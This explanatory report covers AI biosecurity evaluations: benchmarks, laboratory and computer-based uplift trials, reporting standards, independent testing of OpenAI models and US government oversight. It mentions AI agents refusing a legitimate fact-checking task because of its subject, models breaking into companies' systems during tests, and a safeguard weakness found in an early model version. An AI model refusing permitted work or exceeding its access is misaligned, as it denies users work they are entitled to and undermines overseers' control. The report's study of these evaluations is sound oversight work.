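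Saturated tests still have some uses. If a small model, or one whose developer removed hazardous material from its training data, fails a test that every leading model passes, it probably lacks some capability that they have. Evaluators can also use old tests to link new ones into a continuous record, provided they run some models on both. SecureBio does this on a public dashboard that covers more than three years and nine companies. It combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method behind Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. The index makes progress easier to follow, but a one-point rise does not correspond to any known amount of harm.

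### Does the capability bear on the outcome?

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined what eight developers had published about their biological evaluations. To their knowledge, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had done any. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's, while Meta gave little detail.

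They considered VCT considerably more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it tests practical knowledge relevant to misuse. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, inserts artificial errors into published protocols and asks the model to find them. Real errors may look different, and an attacker could read the correct protocol instead. A model might therefore have the skill this test measures without removing any obstacle for an attacker.

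Other evaluations were hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials with human participants, the warning level was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, so the warning level was 125 per cent. That would make sense if the scale went above 100 per cent, but the published description did not give the scale.

Ho and Berg's central point is that low scores are more informative than high scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could substantially help an amateur. Models with this ability pass a certain quiz 95 per cent of the time, and models without it pass 60 per cent of the time. A pass raises the evaluator's estimate only to about 28 per cent, while a failure lowers it to about 3 per cent. A pass becomes even less informative as harmless models also learn to pass.

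A failure is less reassuring when elicitation is poor. If poor prompting made dangerous models fail the same quiz 30 per cent of the time instead of 5, a failure would lower the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20 to about 16 per cent.

Sceptics of AI-enabled biological attacks have two further objections that Ho and Berg think the evaluations did not fully address. The first is that laboratory work requires hands-on skills, which a text-based test cannot measure. Ho and Berg accept this but suspect that sceptics exaggerate it, because virologists do not seem to regard a lack of these skills as a far bigger obstacle than others, and people can put some tacit knowledge into words. The second objection is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and difficult to acquire unnoticed. But quite a lot of people already have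 access to one, so this does little to stop an insider.

Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. These conclusions are consistent because a score can be high enough to remove the earlier reassurance without proving a danger.

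More recent reviews make a similar distinction. Chan and colleagues write that benchmark performance "does not establish end-to-end experimental capability", and they advise against extrapolating from a single benchmark or group of users. Peppin and colleagues had similarly called for assessments that more closely resemble real conditions. SecureBio, whose tests many developers use, said in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question".

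In an August 2026 preprint, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, University of Virginia data scientist Stephen Turner reviews hundreds of papers to establish what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of risk. The formula for expected harm illustrates this gap, because a benchmark score is at best indirect evidence about only one of its terms, the chance of success, and only at some stages.

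When Turner used a group of AI agents to fact-check a draft, nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject matter, so he finished the job by hand. Because of such refusals, a score from a test with some safeguards switched off, such as GPT-5.5's, may greatly overstate the help an ordinary user can get from the protected version.

### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio accepts most of these criticisms but disputes what follows from them. It ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers:

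1. Theoretical arguments, including interviews with experts and forecasting exercises.
2. Evaluations of the model on a computer, from multiple-choice quizzes to long agentic tasks.
3. Real-world uplift studies, in which people attempt laboratory work with and without AI.
4. Actual incidents and near misses.

Each tier of evidence is more convincing than the one before, but costs more or arrives later. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again. An uplift study large enough to give a clear result costs millions, and SecureBio expects researchers to repeat one perhaps once a year. Incidents would be the strongest evidence, but waiting for them defeats the purpose of testing. Even after an incident, investigators might struggle to show that the attacker would have failed without AI.

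SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development. A drug that works in a test tube may not work in a patient, but no company would run a full clinical trial on every compound it could make. The comparison is fair, but drug developers can judge their laboratory tests against decades of trial results, while AI evaluators have very few. SecureBio considers only one uplift study so far large enough to count, a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes that trial and another from the same month as the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI biosecurity risk empirically.

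SecureBio's argument is a good answer to people who would dismiss benchmarks and rely only on laboratory trials. SecureBio tested three successive OpenAI flagship models between April and November 2026, and a yearly trial could not have covered each of them. Without evaluations, OpenAI would have had to decide on each release using theory and an out-of-date trial. The argument also addresses saturation and leaked answers reasonably well, since evaluators can introduce a harder test before the old one stops working and can keep questions private.

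Keeping tests private, however, makes it harder for outsiders to check them, and the case for privacy grows stronger the more closely a test resembles a real threat. SecureBio concedes that sharing private tests with auditors reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Using benchmarks to rule out danger is also sound in principle, but it is less useful now that the leading models pass most of the knowledge tests. SecureBio warns that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly flagging a safe one.

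The most serious criticism, that a high score may be weak evidence of harm, is still unresolved. SecureBio acknowledges that the link between evaluation performance and potential harm is "poorly understood". It also warns that real-world effects may arrive suddenly even when scores rise smoothly, as happened when coding agents became good enough for everyday work. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio expects biological risk to emerge along a spectrum instead of at a single clear line. Effects could still arrive suddenly if usefulness increases quickly over part of that spectrum, but nobody can say beforehand which benchmark score marks the start of the increase.

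SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use measurements such as antibody levels to estimate protection without waiting for people to fall ill. During a laboratory trial, researchers would record how participants used the model and where its advice failed. They would then check whether the model shows the same weakness on a benchmark task about the same method, and whether newer models still have it.

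Comparing benchmark scores with trial results is the most promising part of the argument because researchers could use a few expensive trials to interpret many cheap tests and discard benchmarks that predict nothing. But they would need trials of several generations of models, with similar tasks and participants. With only two trials, a straight line will fit the results perfectly whether or not the benchmark predicts anything.

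## What have trials with human participants found?

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with people who do not. SecureBio ranks these trials above any test of a model alone, but few teams have run one in biology. The largest took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 and found no significant effect on its main outcome. However, among novices who worked at a computer, those with models of the same generation did several times better than those without.

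### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to use AI or work without it, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might choose AI, and they might have done better even without it.

In most biology trials, the comparison group can use the internet but not AI, so the result measures what a model adds to a search engine. Keeping AI out of this group is difficult because search engines now display AI summaries and anyone can open a chatbot. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift trials. One interviewee contrasted the difficulty of excluding AI with drug trials, where people in the comparison group probably can't get the drug.

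Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. Completing a whole procedure is close to what evaluators worry about, but few novices may manage it. Counting the steps each person completes gives more information, though partial progress may never lead to a finished product. Careful teams register their main outcome beforehand so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

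Researchers define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use it for any increase in performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. A trial with students can directly measure how much AI improves their performance, but it gives only indirect evidence of how much AI would help bad actors carry out harmful tasks.

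Finally, the trial needs enough people. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, a common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constant 8.6 gives 90 per cent power to detect an improvement, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

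### The first trials, in 2024

RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, randomly assigning each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time.

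OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, since RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023 and GPT-4 from the same year. Even when they were run, neither trial could rule out that the models helped. With 15 teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

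### Novices in a real laboratory

The research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that normally block hazardous requests.

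Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who judged their work did not know which participants had it. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two couriers mixed the groups' samples before passing them on.

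Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because far fewer people finished than anyone had expected:

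| Completing the central tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and leading forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Under the planning assumption, the formula gives about 73 people per group, close to the number Hong and colleagues recruited. But if the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent and models double it, a trial would need about 350 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

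Other results suggest the models helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without (P = 0.059). Those with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in success was larger and statistically significant (P = 0.025). This second result warrants some caution because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups unequal again, and because the researchers tested four tasks separately. With four independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 is about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴).

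After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because anyone who gets past an early step is counted again at later ones, but they suggest that the models helped people start the work and get further into it.

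The participants' records show that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but often made mistakes when a task required exact DNA sequences. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

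Active Site concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect. This conclusion is fair for the average novice using mid-2025 models, if "large" means something like a tripling. The trial is much weaker evidence about unusually able or persistent people, and misuse is more likely to depend on them than on the average novice.

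The trial also made the work easier in some respects than it would be outside a study, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial may underestimate what AI makes possible, because the sessions ended after eight weeks and many participants were still learning to use the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

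The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration and blind judging are also good reasons to trust the main result.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial published in the same month by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, gave a very different impression. Novices answered questions and completed programming tasks from eight sets of tests, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several models and compare the answers.

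The researchers estimate that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, so novices with AI got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5 per cent chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18 per cent.

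On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI, compared with 22.2 per cent for experts. Novices with AI also outscored experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 per cent, experts 33 per cent and novices with AI 25 per cent. Many novices would probably have scored higher by copying a good model's answers. This supports the proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues to include a condition in which the model works alone, since that condition revealed how much of the models' ability the novices failed to use.

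The one notable exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1. The researchers see this as a sign that people and models can achieve more together on open-ended questions. However, leaked answers may have contributed to the result, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted online. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

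Models also did not help on a long virology task for which all participants received the key scientific paper. The internet-only group averaged 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the paper eliminated most of the models' advantage, which on other tasks may have come largely from finding the right information. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, partly because the researchers accidentally left out some of the instructions.

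AI made participants more confident, but they were often wrong. When people with AI said they were completely sure, their answers scored about 45 per cent on average, compared with about 35 per cent for equally sure people without AI. In a laboratory, misplaced confidence can waste days of work.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a similar gain for written work. Non-experts wrote protocols (laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure, and those with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible one than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It checked some protocols in a laboratory to see whether the scores were a good guide.

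With an odds ratio of 4.7, the increase in the number of people who can write a feasible protocol depends on how many could do so without AI. If 1 per cent could, the share would rise to about 4.5 per cent with AI, whereas if 50 per cent could, it would rise to about 82 per cent.

### Why the results differ

These studies used newer models than the 2024 trials did, which helps explain why they found more. Model age can't explain the difference between the two February 2026 papers, because both used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

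A more convincing explanation is the kind of work participants had to do. On a written task, they can submit the model's answer with little change, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something goes wrong. The main laboratory outcome also required success at three tasks, whereas a participant who fails most of a test's questions can still raise the group's average.

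But models do not always produce uplift on written tasks. Participants in the trial by Gupta and colleagues also did only written work, and the model did not produce material uplift in biology. Experts judged long plans that included practical matters such as obtaining resources and avoiding detection, and the trial used a strict rule for material uplift. A model can apparently improve answers to well-defined questions much more than it improves a beginner's plan for a whole project.

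Participants' skill at using AI probably matters too. Some people in the computer-based trial had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Participants in the laboratory trial received four hours of general training. In the laboratory trial's AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

The evidence is mixed on whether practice with the models helps. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding is conclusive, because participants chose how much to use the models, and determined people may both ask more questions and work harder in the lab. Researchers could separate the effects of practice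 and determination by randomly giving half of the AI group much more training in using the models.

The samples are also small. In the computer-based trial, only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the questions for six of the eight sets of tests. They alternated between working with and without AI, which helps account for differences in ability, but ten people cannot represent novices in general. The other 47 participants had scientific backgrounds, and most completed a single programming task.

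Chance alone probably does not explain the whole difference, though, and the effect was probably smaller in the laboratory. If novices start from 5 per cent, the low end of the computer-based trial's range is about 2.4 times as many correct answers. The upper limit of the laboratory trial's pooled estimate is about 2.6, so the two ranges barely overlap.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should not aim for statistical power at all. It describes a pilot with about ten volunteers and concludes that a detailed account of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful than a test of whether uplift occurred, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The records from Hong and colleagues' trial do show how much one can learn this way. But developers must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold,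 and they cannot determine from a description of ten people whether a success was due to the model or to an unusually capable volunteer.

### Comparing one model with another

A developer about to release a model may care more about what it adds to the models people already have than about what AI adds to the internet. Reflection AI, which developed the open-weight model Beam, took this approach in its November 2026 report. It ran Beam and 12 other open models on the same biology benchmarks, which do not directly measure how much a model helps a person in the laboratory.

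The company rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Under this standard, Beam could be very helpful to a novice and still get the lowest level of concern if similar open-weight models were about as helpful.

How impressive Beam's benchmark results look depends on the comparison. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, it scored 61 per cent, 30 points above the reference score for human experts. It also ranked first among the 13 open models tested, but the runner-up scored 60.7 per cent, so Beam adds almost nothing over its rivals.

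The choice of comparison also greatly changes the number of people a trial needs. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed at a task with the internet, 30 per cent with an existing model and 33 per cent with a new one. Using the formula above, a trial would need about 51 people per group to compare the new model with the internet, but more than 4,000 to compare it with the existing model. A small trial comparing two similar models will almost always find no significant difference, so that result is very weak evidence about whether the new one is slightly more dangerous. Developers who run such trials should report how large a difference their data can exclude.

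Comparing models is still reasonable, because withholding a model does little to reduce risk if an equally helpful one is freely available. But, as with thresholds that use a moving baseline, small increases can add up unnoticed. A trial with three groups, one using the internet, one using an existing model and one using the new model, would show both the total uplift and the increase over the existing model.

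### When models change faster than trials finish

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The AI group received two new models during the trial, GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. However, the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models, so it can't show the effect of any single model.

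Unannounced changes to a model are harder to handle. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had noticed a model refusing more requests than before, although its name had not changed. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, researchers may mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until a trial ends.

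The comparison group changes as well. As people get used to AI and more software includes it, a group without AI becomes harder to maintain and less realistic. Two trials of the same model run six months apart may give different results because the second set of participants has had more practice with AI.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that a trial can estimate how much particular models help particular people with a particular task at one time. Developers and governments often want to know other things, such as what people will be able to do with a model after two more years of practice. No single trial can answer that, so the researchers recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. Their evidence is limited, since they contacted 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked for an AI company. But the problems they describe did occur in the laboratory trial.

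A finding of no uplift also goes out of date sooner than a finding of uplift. If a model clearly helps novices, a more capable successor probably will too, unless its safeguards prevent it, but a successor might also help where the earlier model did not. The laboratory trial's main result is therefore already weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its measurement of what novices can do without AI should stay useful for longer. Experts disagreed widely about this before the trial, and researchers can now plan studies around a figure of about 7 per cent instead of 19.

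Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check the models released in between. According to METR's post, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for the LAB-Bench benchmark, though a benchmark is much cheaper to run again. Staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Once a team has recruited participants and set up a laboratory, adding another model costs relatively little.

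This plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. It cannot do so for an open-weight model such as Beam once people have downloaded it, so the trial would have to come before the release. Righetti also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

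Trials with experts will be harder to run because, as Righetti points out, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to discover something new. Developers' highest biological thresholds concern experts, but the laboratory trial included none.

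## Who checks the evaluations, and what is published?

Most of what the public knows about a model's biological capabilities comes from the company that built it. The company chooses most of the tests, interprets the results and writes the model report, and it earns money from the release. To judge its conclusions, outsiders need to know what questions were on the tests, who marked the answers and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability.

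Some details of an evaluation are hazardous to publish. Test questions printed with their answers could teach readers something dangerous, and an exact account of how testers drew out a model's best performance could help others do the same. Other details are harmless, such as the number of questions in a test or the margin of error on a score. A developer therefore has a good reason to withhold the hazardous details, but it can also use that reason as an excuse to withhold the harmless ones.

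The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports from a discussion among evaluators that being open about methods can conflict with limiting the spread of worrying capabilities, and that what to share "remains an open question". In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to explain at least why they developed a test, which risks it examines and in what contexts the results apply. A developer could explain all this in a few sentences without revealing anything hazardous.

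### The STREAM reporting standard

Medical researchers have long had guidelines on what to disclose about a clinical trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers something similar for chemical and biological benchmarks. Researchers at GovAI, METR, SecureBio and elsewhere wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

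| Group | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat model the test concerns, any result that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the scoring method, and how far graders agreed with one another |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on during testing, and the methods used to bring out its ability |
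| Model performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how their test differed from the model's, or why there was no such group |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would show it to be wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, since human marking raises different questions from automatic marking, so no single benchmark has to satisfy all 28.

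The last group is probably the most demanding. If a developer writes only that a model poses no serious risk, readers cannot tell what evidence would have changed that conclusion. STREAM asks the developer to name that evidence and to state whether it did so before testing.

For sensitive content, STREAM recommends that the developer leave the details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the missing material. To be useful, the statement would need to give the third party's findings, for example that it read the questions and they test laboratory troubleshooting at a specialist's level, rather than only confirm that it received the document.

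The standard covers only how well tests are reported, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a poor test. A checklist also would not stop a company determined to deceive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. But a checklist makes omissions easier to notice, and reviewers can then ask about the specific information that is missing.

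### What three developers disclosed in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which they had helped write, to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies could not have been following STREAM, because it came out after their reports. For most benchmarks, two of the three reviewers scored the reporting independently. The three reviewers then settled their disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

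For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one company had disclosed at least part of the information, and for eight of those it had disclosed all of it. No single company came close to that combined record:

- OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for another.
- Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23.
- Google DeepMind's best was 5 of 19.

The companies' reports often left out different information. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic included. Those two companies gave no confidence intervals, so each of the three could have improved its report by adding what the others reported.

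Two of the omissions affected what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but readers could not have known that the choice might hide an improvement.

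Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other sources, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. They acknowledge that their comparison is flawed because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did. Still, a reader who saw only the Gemini scores would not have known that the model was near expert level.

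No company met the other seven criteria. The missing items included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and the conditions that would prove the company's conclusion wrong. Information hazards explain only some of these omissions, because Reed and colleagues counted sensitive details as disclosed if a third party had vouched for them, and a sentence such as "we would change our conclusion if the model scored above 60 per cent" is not hazardous.

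Sample questions are harder to publish safely, but a developer can redact the dangerous parts. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning. A score based on so few questions is also quite uncertain. If the questions were a random sample of the subject, a score of 70 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

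These findings describe three of the most detailed reports of early 2025, and the comparison did not include companies that published less. Practice has changed since then, but at least one gap remains. OpenAI has not set the score that would count as worrying on the long laboratory simulation, one of the exploratory tests for GPT-6.2.

Developers of specialised biological models disclose far less. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented risk assessments for only 2.5 per cent of 1,196 models, or about 30. The figure is approximate because Epoch used AI alone to extract the details for most entries, but only very large errors would change the conclusion that documented assessments are rare.

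### Independent testers and AEF-1

Outside evaluators can check a developer's conclusions by running their own tests. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that SecureBio helped write, and describes how it meets the standard's main requirements.

SecureBio asks for versions of the model as close as possible to the final product, and for others without safeguards. If it thinks its access is insufficient, it says so publicly. It accepts money from some developers to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses whether it was paid. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

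SecureBio also withholds hazardous material. It decides what counts as hazardous by using BioTIER's list of prompts that models should refuse, or outside advice, and then states whether the withheld material affects its conclusions. This is a sensible addition to STREAM's approach because it tells readers whether they could have reached the same judgement from the public text.

SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private so that it can check whether the others have leaked. Developers may not train on the tests, and they receive summary scores instead of results for each question, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions. But developers who want to fix a real problem therefore learn less about where it is.

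None of these rules gives SecureBio a right to test anything. An evaluator that depends on developers for access might soften a report to be invited back, even if it takes no money from them. Publishing its own reports makes this less likely, since readers can compare them with the developer's account.

### The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November. SecureBio published its own summary on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release.

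SecureBio tested the same underlying model without biological safeguards, with only the outer filters switched off, and with full protection. Comparing the results shows how much each layer of protection contributes. This matters because a developer may switch off the outer filters for trusted customers.

SecureBio reported in its preliminary findings on 30 October that one early version had a weakness in its safeguards. OpenAI responded with a changed version, which passed the same test completely. The versions with full safeguards had passed throughout.

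This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before its release, although OpenAI might have found the weakness by itself. It helped that the preliminary report came 18 days before the release, because the final report left only four days to make and test a change.

SecureBio's access has also improved. For GPT-5.5 in April, it had access to two early versions for eight days, both with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. But OpenAI decided how much access to give both times, and another developer could offer less.

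### What government evaluators do

Governments can use intelligence that private evaluators never see, and they can test material too sensitive to share. In the US, CAISI (now CAISSI) leads the unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably handle the classified ones. Little about that work is public.

Even the unclassified work has become harder to follow. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes reports that the administration told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a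 White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) presents this as a threat to the centre's independence.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners, as Scale AI's chemistry benchmark did in October. SecureBio has a contract to develop biological evaluations for the centre. It also belongs to a group doing three years of similar work for the European Commission.

The government's testing framework is also confidential. The White House completed the voluntary scheme in August, and Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* as a test of hacking ability. Rocco reports in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework Public* that 28 organisations asked the White House to release it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that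 the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes more. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), its chemical and biological team evaluates models, develops testing methods and shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The publication also introduces a test that the institute built with SecureBio and that SecureBio then used on GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's experts also work with MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre, so some of what they learn presumably goes into assessments that the public will not see.

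Private findings can still lead a company to delay a release or a minister to act. But STREAM's solution to information hazards requires a third party to state publicly what it has seen. If CAISI does not publish, American developers will have to rely on the British institute or on private evaluators for such statements.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

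| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal rules for the controls, and try to have independent board members check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

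None of the five commitments mentions biology. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to monitoring models in "critical areas", which might include biology. However, the stated purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems unexpectedly. This is understandable after a year in which several models broke into real companies' systems during tests, but an auditor who checked only for unexpected access would learn nothing about biological misuse.

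The accord may still matter for biology if the companies give their auditors a broad remit. It gives outsiders a regular role at six large companies, and the White House is considering whether to make it binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, its terms amount to an instruction to "police yourselves", as Basu (2026) puts it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

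### Should independent testing be compulsory?

SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks found would receive some protection from liability. SecureBio argues that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what outsiders may test, and that nobody requires them to act on the results.

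SecureBio would gain from such a rule, since it sells this kind of testing. It also builds many of the benchmarks that developers use, and its staff helped write both STREAM and AEF-1. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but a government that adopted the rule should commission evaluators who also use other tests. Otherwise a mistake in SecureBio's questions could affect the developer's results, the independent check and the government's own assessment.

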